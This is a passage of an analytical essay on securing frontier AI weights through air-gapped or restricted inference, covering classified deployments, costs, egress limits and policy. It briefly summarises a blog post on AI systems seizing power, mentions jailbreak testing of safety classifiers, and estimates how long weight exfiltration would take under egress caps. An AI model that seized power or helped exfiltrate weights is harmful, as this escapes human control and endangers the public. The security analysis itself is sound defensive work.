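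In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose running the model on the user's own terminal, which can receive data through a broadcast or a diode but cannot send any. They argue formally, under stated assumptions about the attacker, that this leaves fewer ways to attack the system. They have also filed a provisional patent application for parts of the design. The design breaks the loop because the user reads the answer on the screen and nothing has to leave. But it also puts a complete copy of the model in every terminal, and a thief could try to steal the terminal. It is therefore better suited to a user who wants to keep questions private than to a developer who wants to protect valuable weights.

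### What "today" means

RAND concludes that its facilities "can be built today with proven technologies". This seems to conflict with the SL5 draft, which calls for chip security features that current products lack. The two designs have different purposes, which probably explains part of the conflict. Many of those features protect the weights when an intruder has taken over the computer that controls the chips. A facility with fixed software and hardly any connection to the outside gives an intruder fewer chances to take over that computer, so its security depends more on guards, searches and a trustworthy supply of hardware.

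The claim is also more about the components than the finished building. RAND recommends that interested organisations start with detailed design and prototyping, so engineers still have to show that the parts work together with a frontier model. Official guidance is at an early stage too. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats and gaps in AI data centres and offer only basic recommendations.

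RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly odd choice if the service is as slow and intermittent as the one Comer and Young describe. An agency could use it to plan for a flood, but waiting hours for an answer during the flood could be a serious problem.

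Fixed software is the hardest restriction to reconcile with frontier AI. Developers replace their best models every few months and change the serving software even more often. Never updating the software prevents an attacker from slipping in a malicious update, but it also leaves any flaw discovered later unpatched. Staff would have to open the system for each new model, and they might have to redo some of the security proofs if the software changed too.

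### Frontier models on classified networks

Isolated inference already works on a modest scale. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed the weights on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia processors and no internet connection.

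OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the project as a joint effort with Microsoft, and describes Venado as a resource shared by the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that people came to depend on it surprisingly quickly.

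At first the scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Then the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network for nuclear weapons work, which cut off a number of other projects. In response, the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. An air gap can therefore force an organisation to buy separate computers for the people on each side of it.

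Keeping the model current is also difficult. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model" on the classified network. By then, OpenAI had been offering the newer GPT-5 to the public for three weeks.

The Pentagon used a commercial cloud instead. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Claude later ran in classified environments, according to Open's *The Claude War*. Built In reports that Claude was the only model permitted for classified uses until early 2026. This can be true only of the Pentagon, because o3 was already running on a classified network at Los Alamos, which belongs to the Department of Energy.

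Public knowledge of how the Pentagon's copy works comes mostly from a lawsuit. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. To show that it could not sabotage a model the military was using, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can test each model before deploying it. Anthropic also said it could not manipulate Claude on the classified networks, according to Newsday.

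LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports a statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, that an update would also need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, apparently Amazon. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to the military systems to change a model themselves.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these statements, since a company that cannot interfere with a model cannot sabotage it. They are still believable, because a classified network that let a supplier log in from outside would be badly designed. But they also imply a problem for weight security. If Anthropic cannot see what happens to Claude on those machines, it cannot see whether someone is copying the weights. Its logs, approval rules and limits on outgoing data do not apply there, so the weights lack those protections unless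 the host has similar ones.

A model is less useful on a classified network than elsewhere. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military's Claude is more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sits on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and isn't connected to anything that could act in the real world, such as a weapon. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites people familiar with the dispute who said that replacing Claude with a similarly powerful tool on the military's classified networks could take three months or longer.

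### Whose secrets the air gap protects

The usual argument for air-gapped AI is that it protects the customer's data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, warns that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask, and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. An organisation that runs the model on its own isolated network avoids this exposure.

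The same network also gives the weights some protection, since a government that tries to stop a single secret document from leaving will make it hard for an outsider to extract terabytes. It protects them least from the people who run the network, whom the developer has to trust just as it has to trust a commercial cloud company. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that such a relationship can break down while the model is still on the customer's machines. Nobody has accused the Pentagon of copying Claude, but a customer who objects to a developer's restrictions has a reason to want a copy without them.

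Each classified site also holds another copy of the weights. OpenAI was already selling o3 to the public from connected servers when it took the briefcases to Los Alamos. If the chance of theft from those servers was 30 percent, as in the earlier examples, an isolated site with an independent risk of 1 percent would raise the total to 30.7 percent. That increase is small compared with the benefit of letting weapons scientists use the model.

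An isolated site reduces the risk of theft only when it replaces connected copies, as it would for a model that a developer never put online. Each additional site then adds risk. If ten isolated sites each had an independent 1 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 percent. A developer trying to keep such a model safe would have reason to refuse some agencies their own copy and let them share a site instead, as the three nuclear laboratories do.

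## What isolated or restricted inference would cost

A weapons laboratory gives up little by running a model on a network with no internet connection, because its scientists already work on one, but a company that sells the same model over the internet would lose most of its customers. Losing them would cost far more than guards, shielding and slower computers, so developers have a strong reason to prefer restricted inference to isolation. Restricted inference keeps the machines connected but limits the sites, the users or the outgoing data.

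### Buildings and staff

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The estimate comes from researchers who developed RAND's security levels. They don't say how many facilities the money would buy, or whether it includes the chips, which usually cost far more than the building around them. The extra cost of security could therefore be a large or small part of the total.

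Some costs grow with the size of the site, such as the extra shielding that the draft SL5 standard requires for racks that run protected models. Design work, security tests and a vetting office cost nearly as much for a small site as for a large one, so a developer's first isolated site will be expensive for the amount of work it does.

Staffing looks cheap by comparison. The draft requires two authorised people in a shielded room whenever anyone is there, so a room in use day and night needs 336 hours of attendance a week, or about ten full-time jobs after allowing for holidays. At an assumed $400,000 per person, including vetting, that comes to $4 million a year, compared with billions for the cluster. Recruitment may be the harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most trusted staff to go through verified interviews, accept intensive monitoring and obey restrictions after they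 leave. Many qualified engineers could find work at a company without these requirements.

### Slower and emptier machines

Isolated machines also do less work for the same money. The table gives illustrative values for four overheads, and only the first is supported by a published estimate.

| Source of overhead | Basis | Extra machines for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking served answers | Within the published range of 10 to 33 percent | 20% |
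| Encrypting data in use | Assumption | 10% |
| Slow repairs and old software | Assumption | 20% |
| Idle capacity | Assumption | 30% |

The range for checking answers is Rinberg and colleagues' estimate for recomputing every answer. Encryption overhead depends on the chips and on how often data passes between an accelerator and its host computer.

Slow repairs probably matter less than old software. If each server breaks down once a year and a repair takes two days, about 0.5 percent of the servers are out of service at any time. If a repair takes ten days because technicians have to wait for escorts and inspected parts, the share rises to 2.7 percent. But engineers keep finding ways to get more answers from the same chips. If they cut the cost of an answer by 5 percent a month, a site running three-month-old software pays about 17 percent more per answer than an up-to-date one.

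Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to different chips and cloud companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. An isolated site can't send its overflow elsewhere, so it needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and some of them sit idle the rest of the time. A worldwide service might need capacity 30 percent above its average load. A site for one company's staff, who mostly work the same hours, might need 70 percent above, which means about 30 percent more machines for the same work. Jobs that can wait until night, such as generating training data, would use some of the idle capacity.

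Together, the four overheads roughly double the cost of each answer (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.06). A developer that checked only one answer in a hundred and ran research during quiet hours could bring the multiplier down to about 1.3.

### Which uses would survive

A model can work in isolation if everything it needs can arrive in advance and its results are small and not urgent.

| Use | What it needs from outside | In isolation |
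|---|---|---|
| Batch research | Papers and data, delivered beforehand | Works well |
| Coding on internal repositories | A copy of the code inside the network | Works, but new public libraries arrive late |
| Classified analysis | Documents already on the classified network | Works well |
| Scanning a customer's code for flaws | The code, in one delivery | Works if the customer will hand the code over |
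| Web agents | Live websites that respond to each action | Does not work |
| Consumer products | Many users who expect answers in seconds | Does not work |
| Tools on customers' systems | Constant exchange with email, databases and other software | Does not work unless the model moves to the customer |

Restricting inference would affect agents most because they take many steps. An agent that books a trip might make a hundred requests, each depending on the last reply. If screening each reply took an hour, the booking would take about four days, and the price would probably have changed by then. A saved copy of the web would let a model read pages but not book, buy or log in.

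Installing the model on the customer's own isolated network, as the Pentagon's suppliers do, avoids the problem in the last row. But each installation puts another copy of the weights under someone else's control.

### A $17 billion quarter

A developer like Anthropic would put most of its revenue at risk by isolating everything, because most of its business depends on customers reaching Claude over the internet. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The $17 billion is about $185 million a day. Under full isolation, government agencies and companies with batch work would still provide some revenue.

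Anthropic's bills would not fall along with its revenue. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

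At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it had no revenue, that would cover about two years of commitments at $70 billion a year, not counting staff pay.

Anthropic would also need other companies' help to isolate its machines, because it rents nearly all of them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. A tenant needs the landlord's agreement to shield a room, replace the technicians or disconnect the management network.

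Anthropic could seek that agreement early, when it negotiates new leases. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide and manage data centres dedicated to Anthropic, which will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic could ask for isolated sections in buildings that its partners have not finished designing.

### Isolating 5 percent or everything

An invented example shows how the costs differ between isolating one model and isolating all of them. A developer of roughly Anthropic's size already trains in isolation and is deciding how much of its serving fleet to isolate. The assumptions are:

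- Revenue is $68 billion a year, four times Anthropic's third quarter.
- The serving fleet costs $20 billion a year.
- Work costs twice as much on isolated machines, as in the calculation above.
- The most capable model, if only staff and a few partners use it, needs 5 percent of the fleet.
- Secure construction adds $3 billion for that 5 percent or $30 billion for everything, spread over ten years. The larger sum is one reading of IFP's "tens of billions".
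- Keeping the best model from the public loses 5 percent of revenue, and isolating every model loses 80 percent.
- A thief has a 30 percent chance per year of stealing a model on sale and a 6 percent chance of stealing one used only internally. Isolation cuts either risk by 90 percent.

| Per year | 5% isolated, for a model never meant for sale | 5% isolated, for a model otherwise on sale | Everything isolated |
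|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | $1 billion more | $1 billion more | $0 to $12 billion less |
| Construction | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| Lost revenue | None | $3.4 billion | $54.4 billion |
| Total cost | $1.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $45 billion to $57 billion |
| Cut in the risk of theft | 5.4 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| Harm from a theft at which isolation breaks even | $24 billion | $17 billion | $168 billion to $213 billion |

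If the developer isolates everything, only a fifth of the work remains. At double the cost, that work takes $8 billion of machines. The developer therefore saves $12 billion if it can end its other leases and nothing if it can't.

The bottom row shows the total cost divided by the reduction in risk. If a theft would do $50 billion of harm, isolating 5 percent of the fleet is clearly worthwhile, but isolating the whole fleet is clearly not. Full isolation would also protect the weaker models, but a thief gains less from stealing them because open models soon match them.

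The middle column depends mostly on how many customers leave. If a rival sold an equally good model and the developer lost 30 percent of its revenue instead of 5, the break-even point would rise from $17 billion to about $80 billion.

Anthropic lost its best public model in June 2026, when American export controls led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. Its revenue still grew by 47 percent in the next quarter. Customers may be willing to wait two weeks when they have a good second model to use, but they might not stay if the best model were never coming back.

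### Four cheaper restrictions

A developer that can't afford isolation could limit how widely it spreads its best model.

| Restriction | How it helps protect the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Fewer buildings, landlords and staff to trust | Less spare capacity and more dependence on one supplier |
| Late release | No copies on public servers while the model is newest | Sales during the delay |
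| Selected customers | Less outgoing text, so a tighter egress limit | Most sales of that model |
| Weaker models for the public | The best weights stay off public servers | Customers who want the best model |

Going from ten sites to three would cut the yearly risk of theft from 30 percent to 10 percent, assuming, as before, that each site has an independent risk of about 3.5 percent.

Claude Mythos Preview combined the other three restrictions for a while. Anthropic first used it internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, the company said it would not sell the model to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model through Project Glasswing to companies and groups that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions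 more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. The public could buy only the weaker Opus models.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to prevent misuse, and the programme limited who could use the model more than where it ran. Participants could reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. A programme of about 200 organisations could probably have run from one or two sites, but offering the model through three outside clouds gave up some of the advantage of using so few.

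Having few customers makes a tight egress limit practical. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits. At its later price of $125 per million output tokens, the credits would buy at most 800 billion tokens, or about 1.6 terabytes of text. Over five months, that averages 11 gigabytes a day, whereas one busy site of a mass-market service sends out perhaps 6 terabytes a day. If egress were capped at 11 gigabytes a day, a thief would need six months to copy a two-terabyte model, or two weeks for a heavily compressed version. The real limit would need to be somewhat higher, because customers' work comes in bursts and they can buy more than the credits cover.

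### Why filters do not limit a thief

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. This was Fable 5, which shares its weights with the invitation-only Mythos 5. Anthropic priced both at less than half as much as Mythos Preview. A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the request for hacking, biology and chemistry, or signs of distillation.
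2. If they flag it, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service tells the user.
3. If they don't, the shared weights produce the answer.

More than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never fall back to Opus. In those sessions, Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

Even perfect filters would not reduce the abilities of a stolen copy, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters and has no reason to rebuild them. The filters may still work very well against customers. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past them) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

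Limiting who could use Mythos Preview helped protect its weights in April and May, when no public product used a similarly capable model. That protection lost most of its value in June, because a thief could steal an equally good or better model from a server running Fable 5. To offer the public less capability without exposing the stronger model, a developer has to serve different weights, as Anthropic did when it sold only Opus.

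Limits on users can also reduce sales without protecting the weights. Anthropic's rule of keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days may be one example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi) lists the rule among possible reasons for the company's slower growth, along with unpopular Opus models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Nobody has separated their effects.

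### The harm of holding models back

Security engineers could use the best models to repair software before attackers exploit it, so withholding a model delays those repairs. The first 50 or so participants in Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and two hundred organisations are at most 0.1 percent of that number.

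The delay may do less harm than one would expect from these numbers. Anthropic writes that people now struggle to check, report and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. Running more copies of the models would therefore help less than adding people to fix the flaws, although the models can also write repairs. Some defensive work could continue in isolation. Scanning source code needs only one large delivery of data and produces a short report, but testing a hospital's live network requires a connection to it.

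*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, makes a broader case. *Beware delaying public deployment* is mainly about two dangers: an AI system that seizes power for its own ends, and a small group that uses AI to do so. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company uses its newest model internally to build the next one, whether or not it sells either.
2. The internal model's goals influence its successor's, so blocking the successor's release may come too late.
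3. Meanwhile, outsiders judge AI by the older models they can use, so the public and most officials don't see what is coming.
4. Delaying release without delaying internal use therefore widens the gap between what the company can do and what everyone else can understand or resist.

The post concludes that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. (Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research slows one kind of internal use.) Letting a few partners use the model, as in Glasswing, would miss most of the benefit.

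The post presents this conclusion tentatively and also gives reasons to doubt it. A delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also speeds up rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers, and the post suggests this may be the biggest drawback of releasing early.

A mass release also makes theft more likely, because it puts the model's weights on many more machines. The post gives this little emphasis and mentions theft only as one way a dangerous model might get out. If the risk of theft is 30 percent a year for a model on sale and 6 percent for an internal one, each month of delay avoids about two percentage points of risk. That is a modest benefit for a model that rivals will match in four months, and it could easily be worth less than earlier repairs to hospitals and power grids. It is a much better reason to delay a model whose theft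 would let a rival automate its own research.

Isolation also doesn't have to hide a model's abilities, because a developer can let outside testers into an isolated site and publish what they find. According to the post, this would provide some of the benefits of release, but its author thinks people learn a model's true abilities best when everyone can use it. Mythos Preview is mild evidence against that view, because governments and software companies took it very seriously even though it wasn't publicly released.

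### Competition and public money

A company that isolates its best model bears the cost while its rivals go on selling theirs. IFP calls this a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage unless the other leading companies do too. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In August, one blogger, writing at ai.rud.is, judged that GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5 and freely available. Once customers can get an equal model elsewhere, a company that withholds its own loses more sales, and a thief would gain less by stealing it.

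A strong company could probably afford partial isolation, but it would notice the cost. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15 percent in the third quarter, or about $2.5 billion. The middle plan in the example costs $1.2 billion a quarter, nearly half of that, while the plan for a model never meant for sale costs about $0.3 billion. Anthropic may not be able to pass the expense on to customers, since price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

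Mowshowitz reads the company's October share prospectus to mean it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Some voluntary restraint is therefore possible despite competition, but a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up part of the market.

Companies also have too little reason to pay because much of the harm from a theft falls on others. IAPS makes this point about harm to national security and to competitors. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The middle plan, which costs $4.7 billion a year and cuts the risk by 27 percentage points, prevents an expected $6.75 billion of harm. Only $1.35 billion of that harm would have fallen on the developer, so it would rationally refuse the plan. A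 public payment of $3.4 billion a year would make the plan worthwhile for the developer and still leave everyone else better off.

A government could also require security instead of paying for it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, drew on seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to compare four approaches:

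| Approach | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers who sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements, but the pattern makes sense for isolation. A company will not join a voluntary scheme that costs it billions, so voluntary schemes have to require less. Federal authorisation might work better for isolation than its rating in the table implies, because agencies that buy classified services already accept slow updates and limited connections.

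Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers of advanced models would need to have strong security for their weights, test it regularly and work with the government against major attackers. A common rule would stop American rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less on security. It would not bind Chinese developers, and the fixed costs would be harder for small companies to bear than for Anthropic.

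IFP proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy first fund small inference-only facilities, which could serve government users and host a model that turned out to need protection after training. If these pilots succeeded, full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. Developers would not have to use the sites immediately, so the plan would preserve the option of isolation without forcing anyone to give up customers now.

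Public ownership doesn't guarantee security. IAPS warns that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and a developer would have to trust government staff with its most valuable files. IFP's small pilots are easier to support than its full programme because they risk far less money and would replace many of the guesses in the example above with measured costs.
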